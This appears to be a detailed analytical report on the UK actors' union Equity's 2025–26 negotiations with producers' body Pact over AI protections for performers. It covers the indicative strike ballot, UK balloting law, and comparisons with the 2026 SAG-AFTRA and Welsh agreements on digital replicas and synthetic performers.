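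Film and television producers generally argue that better enforcement of existing law would be enough. OpenAI similarly told the government that the UK already has relevant protections, though it accepted that targeted legislation could fill gaps. Better enforcement is a reasonable answer to the misuse of a scan, where data protection law already gives the actor rights, but it doesn't help the narrator, who has no right to enforce.

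The most important question for the dispute between Equity and Pact is whether a performer could sign the right away. Some performers told the government that they wanted control they could never transfer, while organisations that represent them commercially often wanted the right to be transferable. If a producer can demand the whole right as a condition of the job, a newcomer is no better off than she is with her performers' rights today. Bosher would make the right unwaivable and suggests the law could require payment for any transfer. But a producer is unlikely to pay for a replica if the actor can withdraw permission halfway through the edit. Equity's idea of licences for agreed uses and periods lies between the two, but someone would still have to negotiate the terms. The British Copyright Council, which represents creative industry bodies, asked the government to study how any new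 law would affect the industry's longstanding industrial relations procedures before it recommends one.

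## The December 2025 ballot and the threat of industrial action

### The vote

The ballot ran from 4 to 18 December 2025. Equity asked members if they would be willing to refuse a digital scan on set "to secure adequate AI protections", according to Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV*. Only members who had worked under a Pact-Equity agreement since 2021 could vote, and Equity had never balloted this whole group before.

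Press reports give two sets of figures for the ballot. On the day of the result, Screen Daily and Televisual's *Equity vote yes on possible AI strike* reported a 99% yes vote on a 75% turnout, with 7,746 people eligible. A week later, InPublishing's *Equity announces indicative ballot results on AI protections for performers* reported a 99.6% yes vote on a 75.1% turnout, with 7,732 eligible. C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote* gives the same turnout and electorate as InPublishing. The more exact figures are probably the final ones. None of these outlets explains why the electorate fell by 14, but Equity may have corrected its list.

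On the final figures, about 5,807 people voted, and about 5,784 of them voted yes. The yes voters made up roughly 75% of everyone eligible, so they would have won even if all 1,925 non-voters had voted no. Nearly four times as many people voted yes as had signed the open letter in June.

### What the members had agreed to

The ballot question combined a demand for AI protections with a willingness to refuse scans. A member who wanted the protections but wouldn't risk a job for them could express this only by voting no or not voting. Some of the 1,925 may have been in that position.

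The result is very strong evidence that performers wanted protections, but much weaker evidence of which protections they wanted, because the question didn't define "adequate". By then the talks were stuck on AI training, according to Sky News' *Actors vote to refuse digital scanning on set*. A voter who would have accepted a deal without a training clause and one who would have rejected it could both have answered yes.

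The vote is weaker evidence that thousands of performers would actually refuse a scan. An actor who refuses in front of a waiting crew might lose the part, a risk that voting yes in December didn't carry. Actors had complained for months that they agreed to scans for this reason. Many of the voters may also never have to choose, if Pact is right that most productions don't scan their cast. Fleming said the result "shows that the workforce is willing to significantly disrupt production", but performers had said only that they were willing to refuse scans, and Equity hadn't asked them about a strike.

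The vote was an *indicative ballot*, which tests members' willingness to act but gives no legal cover for industrial action. Equity was open about this from the start. Televisual's *Equity to ballot members on AI protections* reported on the opening day that the vote was not binding and would not legally cover members who refused a scan. Under UK law, Equity would have to hold a *statutory ballot*, a formally regulated vote, before it could lawfully call industrial action. Equity said it would do so if Pact refused to put the protections the union wanted into the agreements.

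An indicative ballot is still useful to a union as a rehearsal for a statutory ballot, which fails, whatever the majority, unless at least half of those eligible vote. Equity would have needed 3,866 people to vote, and it would still have reached that number if a third of those who voted in December had stayed away.

### What a statutory ballot requires

A producer could ordinarily sue a union that persuades performers to break their contracts. Section 219 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* blocks such a claim if the union acts "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute". But a union that organises action without following the rules on ballots and notice can face legal proceedings. Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Code of practice* (2026), those who can sue include the employer, the employer's customers and suppliers, and members of the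 public whose goods or services the action would delay. The only exceptions to the rules are for certain small accidental failures that are unlikely to affect the ballot result.

Equity would first have to appoint an independent scrutineer, such as a solicitor or an accountant, to report on the vote. At least seven days before voting opened, it would have to notify the balloted members' employers of the vote, giving the total number of workers concerned, their categories and their workplaces. It would also have to send the employers a sample voting paper at least three days before voting opened.

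The ballot paper must include a yes-or-no question on whether the member is willing to take part in industrial action, and specify whether this means a strike or *action short of strike*. In action short of strike, people keep working but refuse part of the work, such as overtime or, here, being scanned. If Equity wanted to keep both options open, it would need a separate question for each. Every paper must also include a warning that members who take part may be in breach of contract, and the union can't add anything to soften it.

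Equity would probably have had to change its December question too. The code advises that nothing on the ballot paper should encourage voters to give a particular answer, but the words "to secure adequate AI protections" arguably do.

If enough people vote, a simple majority decides the ballot. The union must then tell its members and their employers the result, and give the employers notice of the dates when action will begin.

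The Employment Rights Act 2025 changed several of these rules during the dispute. The government's guidance *Trade union law* explains which ballots and actions fall under the old rules and which fall under those in force from 18 February 2026. Online voting followed on 25 August, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Industrial action ballots and notice to employers*.

| Rule | Ballot opened in January 2026 | Ballot opened from 25 August 2026 |
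|---|---|---|
| Minimum turnout | 50% | 50%, until the repeal takes effect |
| Method of voting | Post | Post, online or a choice of the two, or at the workplace if the employer consents |
| Notice of action | 14 days, or 7 if the employer agreed. 10 days if the employer received the notice on or after 18 February | 10 days |
| Length of mandate | 6 months | 12 months |
| Automatic protection of employees from dismissal | Broadly the first 12 weeks. No time limit if the employee's action began on or after 18 February | No time limit |

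The Act also provides for ending the turnout threshold, but the TUC notes that the government has not confirmed a date. Ministers must first consider how non-postal voting has affected turnout.

Because of these dates, Equity had a reason to wait. If it had notified producers on 5 January 2026 and held a two-week postal vote from the 12th, it could have announced the result and given notice of action on 27 January. Members could then have started refusing scans on 10 February, but the mandate would have expired in late July, almost four months before Equity and Pact announced their deal. If Equity had waited until 18 February to open the ballot, a yes vote would have given it a mandate lasting into 2027.

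The rules are also awkward for people who move from job to job. Pact isn't the employer, so Equity has to send the notices to the production companies. It could hold a single vote across many companies if it was in dispute with all of them. But if it failed to send one company the result, any action by that company's workers would lack the support of a ballot. The law also doesn't protect secondary action, meaning action against an employer that isn't a party to the dispute. A dispute with Pact, or with the streamer that commissioned a series, would therefore not necessarily protect action against the production company.

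The vote remains valid if members change jobs afterwards. A production company that a producer sets up for one film after the ballot has closed is a harder case, because it couldn't have received notice of the vote and might argue that it was never part of the dispute.

### What protection a self-employed performer has

Most performers are self-employed, and much of employment law protects only employees. The rules on ballots and notice apply more widely because section 235 of the 1992 Act gives "contract of employment" a wide meaning, which takes in any agreement by an individual to carry out work or services personally for someone else. A self-employed actor can therefore vote in a statutory ballot, and the production company counts as her employer. Section 296 has a similarly broad definition of "worker", which covers someone who personally provides services to anyone other than a professional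 client. An actor hired to play a part would normally fit that definition.

Section 219 protects whoever persuades an actor to break her contract, but not the actor herself, which is why the voting paper carries a warning. A successful ballot therefore strengthens Equity's legal position much more than the actor's.

A performer's main protection would be the rule against dismissal for taking part in lawful official action. Brightmine's *Employment Rights Act 2025 essentials* says this covers any "worker", but the government's guidance refers to employees. The wide definition in Section 235 applies only to the sections on ballots and notice, so a self-employed performer shouldn't count on this protection if a producer ends her contract. She might argue that she was really an employee, but she would have to prove it after losing the job.

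### An actor refuses a scan

Suppose an actor arrives for work and the production asks her to be scanned. If her contract doesn't mention scanning, she can argue that she never agreed to it, so refusing may not be a breach. The difference between the two kinds of ballot matters most if her contract requires her to attend scans.

Without a statutory ballot, the courier actor refuses at her own risk. Screen Daily reported on legal advice that Equity published for performers in Britain in 2023, when American actors were about to strike. The strike was not lawful under UK law, so anyone who joined it in Britain would have no protection against dismissal or a claim for breach of contract. If Equity encouraged them to join, it would also be acting unlawfully and could face damages or an injunction. The courier actor would be in much the same position, and the 99.6% vote in December would make no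 legal difference. Equity could advise her about her contract, but it couldn't safely tell the whole cast to refuse.

In practice, replacing a lead halfway through a shoot means refilming her scenes, so a producer who needs her more than the scan will probably look for another way to do the shot. A dancer hired for two days can't rely on the producer to do the same for her.

If Equity wins a statutory ballot and gives the company ten days' notice, it can openly call on the whole cast to refuse, and the company can't sue it merely for persuading them to break their contracts. This helps each actor considerably, because the producer has to deal with the whole cast instead of one person. An actor who refuses may still be in breach of her own contract, however. If she is an employee, dismissing her for refusing would be unfair however long the action had lasted. If she is self-employed, she may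 have to rely on the terms of her contract and the producer's reluctance to replace her.

A ballot would help a performer less if she had not yet signed a contract. The producer could make a scan a condition of the offer and, if she declined, give the part to someone who accepted. A union can prevent this only if nearly everyone who could play the part also refuses.

The 2021 agreement for cinema films bans departures from normal working during a dispute procedure, and refusing a routine scan could count as a departure. It isn't clear that this procedure applies to talks about a new agreement. But the government's code advises unions to complete any agreed procedures before they ballot, so a producer could have argued the point in court.

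### How much a refusal could disrupt

Fleming based his argument that performers could disrupt production partly on Equity's membership, which he put at over three-quarters of the artists working under the agreements. About three-quarters of the eligible members voted yes. If both proportions hold across the industry, the yes voters make up at least 56% of the performers on these productions. That would be more than enough to disrupt a studio during a strike, but a refusal to be scanned affects only productions that scan performers.

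The action would not affect an ordinary television drama with no plans to scan anyone. It would affect films and series with a lot of visual effects, which tend to have large budgets and are often American. Fleming addressed his demands to "the US streamers" as well as Pact, so these productions were a sensible target. Performers would also lose no wages by refusing a five-minute scan, provided that they kept their jobs, whereas few of them could afford a long strike.

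The easiest way for producers to adapt would be to scan performers before the action starts. The union has to give ten days' notice, and at five minutes a person, a mobile pod could scan a cast of 50 in a little over four hours. Anyone who refused during those ten days would have no legal protection. This would work only for productions that had already hired their cast.

A production could also shoot extra angles, use a stunt double or have animators build a digital head by hand from photographs. These methods are older and mostly slower, and the delay would matter most for a production that had planned its effects around scans. Crowd scenes would probably continue as before, because people who work only as extras fall outside the two agreements and apparently had no vote.

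More worryingly for performers, a producer could use digital replicas made without scans, and a long refusal to be scanned might encourage effects companies to get better at making them.

The direct disruption would therefore probably have been modest across the industry but serious for a few expensive productions. But the threat alone can affect producers, because a studio deciding where to shoot a film with hundreds of effects shots has to consider the chance that its cast will refuse scans and that Equity will go on to ballot for a strike. The British Film Commission, which promotes Britain as a place to make films, evidently took the matter seriously. Its chief executive, Adrian Wootton, pointed out that the results "remain indicative", but promised on the day of the announcement that the commission would liaise with both sides to support an agreement. Fleming said that it was up to the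 producers to make the next move when the talks resumed in January.

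## The improved offer of January 2026 and why it came

After the ballot, Equity gave Pact until Monday 19 January 2026 to make a better offer on AI. Pact's negotiators sent new wording late that day. The two sides met the next day and agreed to keep negotiating "in good faith". On Wednesday, BroadwayWorld reported the offer with a long statement from Fleming.

### Before the deadline

Pact's office closed on the evening of 19 December, the day after the ballot result, and reopened on 5 January, according to a notice on the page where Rumney had told producers about the ballot. Unless its staff worked through the holiday, Pact had eleven working days to draft an offer and consult the producers it represents. That is quick for a subject the two sides had discussed for 18 months, which suggests that Pact already had much of the text.

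Neither side publicly showed any sign of moving. Fleming told BBC Radio 4's *The Media Show* that producers had to come back "with a decent offer by January 19". C21Media's *Equity gives update on AI dispute with Pact*, which reported the interview, called the talks a stalemate. It said producers had balked at the extra administrative and legal work that Equity's terms would create while commissioning was falling sharply. A small production company might well struggle to track every copy of every scan, especially those held by an outside effects house.

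According to Fleming, Pact's main argument in the talks was that the technology didn't exist yet or wasn't widely used. He accepted that this was probably true of independent British production. But American productions use the Pact terms as their baseline, and he expected everyone else to follow the Americans. He predicted that if Equity waited, Pact would say in three years that the technology was a normal part of performers' work and ask why the union was objecting now.

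The history of the agreements supports Fleming on this point. The 2021 terms still applied in 2026, so a subject left out of one agreement can stay out for five years. Pact could reply that a badly drafted clause would last just as long.

Fleming was less convincing about how much a refusal would disrupt. He said nobody could do special effects without AI any more, and the work would stop if members declined to be scanned. Effects teams have older, slower methods for many of these shots. He also said 95% of British productions used the agreements, though a month earlier he had put the figure at 90% of film and television.

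### What Pact offered

Equity said that Pact had sent new wording, with improvements to AI protections "which had been in dispute". Neither side has published the text of the offer, so nobody outside the talks can check how large the improvements were or which performers they would have covered.

The phrase "in dispute" may mean that the new wording dealt with AI training, which Sky News reported had been the sticking point in December. But the earlier progress on replicas may not have amounted to agreement, and the two sides could still have been arguing about payment or storage. EconoTimes, citing the Guardian, reported that the November 2026 deal contains no explicit protection on training. If Pact did offer something on training in January, either it fell short of explicit protection or the two sides later dropped it.

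Fleming welcomed the offer but told members that it "doesn't cover everything we've asked for". The further talks would cover AI, royalties and residuals (payments for continued use), pay, self-tapes and fairer contracts. These made up most of the claim Equity had submitted in the summer of 2024.

He also repeated his warning that Equity was prepared to hold a statutory ballot "with the intention to undertake industrial action on upcoming productions" if it decided that the offer wasn't good enough and Pact refused the necessary protections. Upcoming productions were the sensible target, because a production already filming may have scanned its cast.

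Pact seems to have said nothing in public about its own offer, though it may have explained it to its members privately, as it had done with the ballot. BroadwayWorld quoted only Fleming, as did Vibe 107.6's *Actors' union offered better deal over AI protections*, a Sky News report on a local radio station's website. Before the deadline, Pact had given C21Media its December statement again, almost word for word. The description of the offer as "improved" therefore comes from Equity alone. It's probably accurate, since a union threatening action had little reason to flatter the other side, but Equity also wanted to show members that their vote had worked.

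### How far performers had "won"

An improved offer is a proposal that Pact could still change or withdraw. The negotiators reach an agreement in principle when both sides accept a whole package and Equity is ready to recommend it to its members. Once its members approve the agreement, it is ratified and its terms can enter performers' contracts from the agreed date.

In January the talks had reached only the first of these stages. An actor scanned on 22 January had the same rights under the collective agreement as one scanned on the 18th. Equity and Pact reached an agreement in principle in November, which members still had to vote on. According to Creamer, Fleming said it was the first time all featured artists and stunt performers had been given a vote on new terms, so in this round members could reject a deal their negotiators liked.

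Performers could fairly claim in January to have won a concession in negotiations, but not AI protections. Most of the press was careful not to overstate the offer. BroadwayWorld wrote that protections "could be closer to becoming reality", and Morning Star's headline was *Actors hopeful for AI protections*.

### Whether the ballot produced the offer

Fleming said that members' "support and determination" had led to the improved offer, and that the ballot had "focused the minds of producers". His argument rests on the claims that Pact had made no acceptable offer on AI before the ballot, that the ballot made industrial action a credible threat, and that Pact then improved its offer on the day the deadline expired.

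The claim about Pact's earlier offers is true only if the word "acceptable" is read strictly. At the time of the open letter, which 4RFV printed, Pact had presented "no formal counter-claim" on AI, but it made an offer within the next few months, without a ballot. Pact may respond to public pressure of any kind, or it may have been working slowly towards a deal anyway.

Fleming, Equity's general secretary, had been threatening industrial action for some time. At the union's 2025 conference in Derry he said it was "industrial action ready", Televisual reported. The ballot made the threat harder for producers to dismiss, because three-quarters of the eligible members took part and almost all of them voted yes.

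Pact also had reasons to doubt that industrial action would come soon. In evidence to Parliament on a bill to change the balloting rules, Equity had complained that balloting was slow because its members worked on short contracts and constantly moved between jobs. The union found it very difficult to gather the information about workers and workplaces that it had to give employers. Even if Equity had started the process on 20 January, the notice periods and a two-week postal vote would have delayed the first refusals until late February.

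The industry's weakness made the threat harder to judge. Companies with few commissions can't easily withstand delays, and Fleming had argued in Derry that British production depended heavily on American money. But a performer who has had little work is less likely to risk a part by refusing a scan, and if American productions went elsewhere, Equity's members would lose jobs too.

The timing of the offer is the best evidence for Fleming's account. It came 32 days after the result, with Christmas in between, and on the last day Equity had allowed. The most obvious rival explanation is ordinary bargaining, in which negotiators often hold back a concession until the deadline. Pact had been expecting to meet Equity in January whatever the result. On the day of the announcement, Fleming spoke of "when we return to the table in January", so the ballot doesn't explain why the talks resumed.

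However, a deadline has little force unless missing it has unpleasant consequences. The two sides had planned to finish by the end of September 2024, and that date passed without a deal. The comparison isn't perfect, since finishing a whole agreement is much harder than sending a new draft on one subject. Still, only the January deadline was backed by a ballot, so deadline bargaining seems more like a description of how the ballot worked than an alternative to Fleming's explanation.

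Earlier progress is a stronger objection to crediting the ballot with the improved offer. If Pact's drafts on replicas were nearly ready in December, it could have finished them in January without a vote, and its speed in producing the new wording fits this explanation well. The ballot might then have affected only the date or the last few concessions. Pact's drafts from before and after 18 December would help settle the question, but neither side has released them.

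The American talks are a poor explanation for the January offer. SAG-AFTRA and the American studios began negotiating on 9 February, three weeks after Pact sent its wording, according to C21Media's *SAG-AFTRA, AMPTP reach tentative deal as optimism for strike-free 2026 grows*. Pact therefore could not have copied terms from those talks. Producers knew the talks were coming, but this gave them a reason to hold back, because the American union could have demanded anything they conceded in Britain.

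The ballot probably explains why Pact made a new offer in January instead of some months later. It probably improved the terms too, though nobody outside the talks can say by how much. The claim that the ballot secured the final deal is weaker, since ten more months of bargaining and a new American contract came in between.

### The talks from February to October 2026

In January, Fleming said that "the coming weeks" would be instrumental in securing the protections. Neither side announced an agreement in those weeks, and few details of the meetings became public.

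In April, Equity sent a delegation to Los Angeles, where it attended several sessions of the American negotiations and met separately with producers covered by the Pact agreement (The Canary, *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark*, 2026). The American talks broke off on 15 March and resumed on 27 April, so the delegation was probably there in the last few days of the month. The trip made sense because American streamers also rely on the Pact terms, and Equity could put its case to such companies directly.

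In June, Fleming hoped the talks were in their "closing weeks", but he also called on Pact and the streamers to "propose a package" that matched the contract American performers had just approved. This suggests that the January offer, and whatever Pact had added since, still fell short of what Equity would accept.

Royalties also remained a problem. Fleming argued that if American standards were acceptable on AI, producers should also introduce equivalent royalties wherever the British agreements had nothing as good. Pact had defended its AI terms in December by pointing to other countries, and Fleming was now using the same comparison to ask for money. Pact could fairly have answered that the two countries' payment systems differ, and that a union can't take the better terms from each. Fleming's request left room for this answer, since he asked for American royalties only where the British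 terms were worse.

The talks, described as being in their "closing weeks", continued until November. Little about them became public over the summer and early autumn, when Equity was also campaigning for a personality right, which only the government could provide. It isn't clear which subject held up the agreement longest. AI may have been settled well before pay or royalties, or the two sides may have left it until the end.

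Equity does not appear to have called a statutory ballot. The Canary in June and EconoTimes in November mentioned only the indicative vote, and when the deal was announced Fleming credited members with "voting for potential industrial action". The threat of industrial action had meanwhile become easier to carry out, because from late August the union could have balloted online instead of posting papers to members' homes, one of the difficulties it had described to Parliament. It would still have had to work out who was employed where.

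Equity had good reasons not to use the threat while Pact was still negotiating. A second vote with a lower turnout would have weakened its position, and a successful one would have forced it to decide whether to ask performers to risk their jobs. In its next vote on the dispute, which opened on 16 November, Equity asked members whether to accept the deal.

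## The American and Welsh agreements of June 2026

Two other groups of performers secured AI protections while Equity was still bargaining with Pact. On 4 June 2026, members of the American union SAG-AFTRA ratified a contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the big Hollywood studios and streaming services. Four days later, Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* reported a much smaller agreement between Equity and Welsh producers.

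The American contract was more relevant to the talks with Pact, because companies such as Netflix and Disney must follow it at home and also hire British performers on terms based on Pact's. AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) lists films, scripted prime-time drama and streaming programmes among the work the contract covers. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 and raises minimum pay by 3% a year.

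### Replicas of real performers

The previous contract, which ended a 118-day strike in 2023, already required producers to get a performer's consent for most uses of a digital replica, and to pay for those uses. Many of the new terms close gaps in those rules. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the new terms individually.

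The first gap concerned replicas made without a scan. The main protections apply to an "employment-based" replica, one that a producer makes in connection with the performer's job on a film or series. Producers can now build a replica from footage they shoot for the film, and the old wording left some doubt about whether such a replica counted as employment-based. Under the new contract, it does. If the actor playing our motorcycle courier worked under this contract, the producer would need the same consent for a digital courier made from her footage as for one made from a scan.

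Producers could also alter a performance digitally without further consent, as long as they stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". A producer might have argued that a line added after the performer had finished the scene was "scripted". "Scripted" now covers only a script the performer had received by her last day performing the scene.

The rule on dubbing changes more sharply. Under the 2023 contract, a producer could use a replica to make an actor speak another language without asking her. The new contract requires her consent, but only for productions that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. The right belongs to the actor on screen, so a German dubbing actor who would otherwise have voiced the part benefits only if the American actor refuses.

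Some performers have their own replicas, which producers can hire. The fee used to be entirely negotiable, so hiring a replica could cost less than hiring the performer. Now the producer must pay at least the minimum rate for a day's acting, plus residuals wherever a live performance would have earned them.

Producers must limit access to a replica to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised use or copying. This standard is fairly soft, since several effects companies may legitimately need the same file. The Association of Talent Agents does not list a duty to delete a replica after the edit, a requirement Olivia Williams had wanted in Britain.

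The transfer rule is stronger. A studio may sell a replica to a company that has no contract with the performer. The original producer now remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the replica rules and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and can't withhold approval unreasonably. The rule would help least if the seller was a single-film company that had since closed.

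Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but they don't have to volunteer it. The contract also doesn't appear to stop them from making the scan a condition of the job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin on the earlier terms, told members that a producer could refuse to hire anyone who wouldn't agree to a replica, and the Association of Talent Agents lists no change on this point. American performers at least learn about the scan in advance and can decide whether they still want the part.

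Another clause bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. Without it, studios could have kept filming with digital copies of striking performers. The contract also bans nude or sexual replicas of children and restricts the use of fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans. On AI training, the union obtained only notice and a discussion when a producer sells certain licences to outside companies.

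### The test for synthetic performers

The contract defines a "synthetic" quite narrowly. Generative AI must have created it, for a role in which the producer has hired no human. It must give the clear impression of a real performer without being recognisable as any particular one, and no human may have voiced it. An AI-generated courier voiced by an actor would therefore apparently fall outside the definition.

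Since 2023, producers who want to use a synthetic performer have had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with the union over it. Producers now also accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production, compared with both a live performer and a digital replica.

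The comparison with a replica makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose the producer wants a generated courier because the fall from the motorbike is too dangerous. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the union would ask why a replica of one of its members couldn't do the fall. He said the two technologies had very similar capabilities, but a replica is based on a real performer, who has to consent and be paid. On this reading, danger alone would rarely justify using a synthetic performer. A character who is artificial in the story might be easier to justify.

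If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than a human performer's pay for the role. Crabtree-Ireland expected bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is a long time for a production that has already booked its studio and crew.

SAG-AFTRA had sought a simpler rule, named after Tilly Norwood. *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) reported on the proposal in March. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Pact had made much the same argument against Equity's AI demands.

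The tax would have removed the saving on the performer's fee, but a rich production could have paid it. The test that replaced it could cost a producer more. The amount depends on the arbitrators, who, according to TheWrap, have no agreed definition of "significant additional value".

### The criticisms and the union's replies

RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reports that critics within SAG-AFTRA called the test too vague to hold and predicted that studios would probe its limits. The critics have a point, because a producer could argue that the money saved on the courier paid for a better chase and so added value to the film. "Do not intend to use" is also weaker than "will not use", even though the union can take a breach to arbitration.

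Law firms have described the clause differently. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026) says producers "must now show" the additional value before they use a synthetic in a human role. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, written for employers, mentions only "a bargaining process". Both are short summaries, but a studio that took the second view would expect to secure the use of a synthetic through negotiation.

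Crabtree-Ireland answers that companies are uncertain too, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". This is plausible while no studio wants to be the first to lose an arbitration. It will become less plausible if an arbitrator rules for a producer, because other producers can then copy what the arbitrator allowed.

Chuck Slavin, a background actor who had run against the union's president, Sean Astin, in 2025, objected to the contract, telling the Los Angeles Times that it "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers". The Miami Herald also ran the report, as *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios*. Crabtree-Ireland conceded in The News International's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026) that the terms were not a complete ban, but called them "a very strong disincentive". The 2023 contract had already allowed synthetic performers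 after bargaining, so the new one makes them harder to use.

Another complaint was that the union can't call a strike over AI until 2030. World Socialist Web Site's *Vote NO on the SAG-AFTRA tentative agreement* (2026), a partisan call to reject the deal, argued that the union had given up the strike threat for the years when AI replacement and industry restructuring were likely to peak. The studios had asked for a contract of four years instead of the usual three. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only after the employers "made it worthwhile to members". In an interview quoted in Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland said the AI terms had to be good enough for the union to be confident in a four-year contract.

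A three-year contract would have ruled out a strike until mid-2029 anyway, so the concession delays the union's next chance to strike by one year. That year could matter a great deal if synthetics, which the studios called hypothetical in 2026, are routine by 2029, because the union will have to rely on arbitration under a test that both sides wrote before it had been tried in practice.

The World Socialist Web Site's better argument was that individual consent leaves each performer to negotiate alone over replicas, so companies can pressure people into signing away their rights to get work. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 bulletin largely supports this. The union defended its approach by saying that performers would at least make "an informed decision", but that helps an actor more if they have other offers.

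The low turnout is a weaker criticism. *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026), the union's announcement, reports that members approved the agreement by 91.42% to 8.58% on a turnout of 19.25%, so only about 18% of eligible members voted yes. Turnout was roughly half that of 2023, when 78.33% voted yes on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA.

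Astin praised the "strength" of the membership in the announcement but didn't address the low turnout, which has a fairly innocent explanation. Dalton reported that almost everyone expected the contract to pass and that a walkout had never seemed likely, whereas the 2023 vote followed months on strike. Fewer than 2% of eligible members voted no, which suggests indifference more than anger. Still, the result is weak evidence of how many American performers would act to defend these terms, and Equity's 75% turnout in December was much more impressive in this respect.

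### Equity's response

Equity congratulated SAG-AFTRA on 10 June and said its own members would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections". An Equity delegation had sat in on some of the American negotiations in April, so the union already knew a good deal about what the studios might accept. The Canary reported that Fleming described the contract as setting minimum terms on scanning, consent, the security of replicas and payment, along with a commitment to favour human performers.

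"Global" overstates the reach of a contract between one country's union and its employers. But Pact itself had invited comparison with the American terms in December, and those terms had improved since then. An American studio would also have found it awkward to explain why it needed an actor's consent to a digital replica made without a scan in the US but not in the UK. Pact's smaller members could more easily defend the difference, since they had taken no part in the American deal and don't have a studio's legal department to administer its terms.

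The American terms on no-scan replicas and on transfers would add much more in Britain than a clause on data security. UK data protection law already obliges companies to keep personal data secure, but British performers have few other ways to control a replica or to hold its next owner to what was agreed.

The demand was also risky for Equity. Fleming's list of what the standard covered didn't include AI training, which the 2025 open letter had called a red line. Pact could therefore meet the American standard without conceding the point that had stalled the talks in December. Fleming evidently wanted more than the American terms, though, since he said that the foundation "must now be built on".

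The American royalties Fleming was asking for had also just become more valuable. When a fifth of a streaming service's subscribers watch a title, the studios must now pay a bonus fund 35% of the residuals the title's actors earn, up from 25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*.

### The Welsh agreement

Equity's other agreement that summer was with Teledwyr Annibynnol Cymru (TAC), the trade body for independent television producers in Wales. It sets minimum pay and conditions for performers in programmes that TAC's members make for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. Equity members who had worked under the previous terms in the past five years voted on the agreement between 12 and 22 May, and all who voted approved it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh TV performers secure landmark AI protections in new industry agreement*. Neither Nation.Cymru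 nor Morning Star reports how many people voted.

Under the new terms, nobody may digitally recreate, reuse or exploit a performer's voice, likeness or performance without prior informed consent and appropriate safeguards in the contract. Producers must also be more open about how they use AI. Equity believed the deal was one of the first UK collective agreements with specific AI protections.

The consent rule depends on what the producer does with the performer's likeness, not on how the producer captured it, so it should cover a replica made without a scan. It also seems to go further than Pact's 2021 films agreement, under which a producer could make a replica for the same film without separate permission. Consent must be prior and informed, and an actor who signs a vague release on the morning of the shoot has arguably not given informed consent. The press accounts don't mention any rule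 against refusing to hire a performer who refuses consent. They also don't explain whether "exploit" includes AI training, though Simon Curtis, Equity's official for Wales, said performers couldn't accept a future in which their performances are "scraped, replicated and monetised" without consent or payment.

The agreement was a useful but limited precedent for Pact. It showed that British producers could accept a general consent rule and still call the result "workable", as TAC's chair, Llyr Morus, did. However, TAC was negotiating for productions with a single commissioner. The concession probably made little difference to its members if they rarely scan anyone, whereas some of Pact's members work on effects-heavy series for American streamers.

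The Welsh agreement also raised minimum fees by 7.5%, backdated to July 2025, and started a two-year trial of new payments for programmes that stay available on S4C Clic, BBC iPlayer and other online channels. It lasts until 31 December 2027, so Equity can renegotiate its AI terms in Wales two and a half years before the American contract expires.

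## What the November 2026 deal says about replicas and synthetic performers

When Equity opened the vote on its deal with Pact on 16 November 2026, it announced that it had secured protections for performers' digital likenesses. Its public summary left out the detailed AI terms, according to EconoTimes. The Guardian reported those terms, and EconoTimes summarised its report, while Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) reposted part of it. Both accounts therefore depend on the Guardian's reading of the deal. Neither Equity nor Pact appears to have published the agreement, so only a few phrases of its wording are public.

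### The rules on replicas

Under the reported terms, a producer would need a performer's permission for each project that used her digital replica, and would have to pay her for the use. The producer could give access to the replica only to people with a legitimate business need. During a strike, it couldn't use the replica in any way that required her consent.

The permission rule is probably the most valuable. Cedar News reports that contracts will make clear that a producer has permission to use an actor's replica in a specific project, not "blanket consent". Blanket consent might let a producer use the replica in any production, indefinitely. The 2021 films agreement already required consent before a producer used a performer's likeness in an unrelated film, but it apparently didn't stop a producer from asking for that consent at the start, in one clause covering all later films. Under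 the new rule, the producer would have to ask the actor again for each project. An actor scanned while unknown could then ask for a higher fee, or refuse, once she was famous.

The public accounts don't give the size of the payment. Under the American contract of 2023, producers had to pay for the number of days the performer would otherwise have worked in person, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. If Pact accepted the same formula, a digital courier who replaced one day's work on a film with a budget of £3 million or more would have cost at least £630.80 at the rates of early 2026, including all use fees. A stunt performer cost at least £687, so the producer would save about £56 on the fee but have to pay for the effects work. With a token payment, the replica could be much cheaper than the stunt performer.

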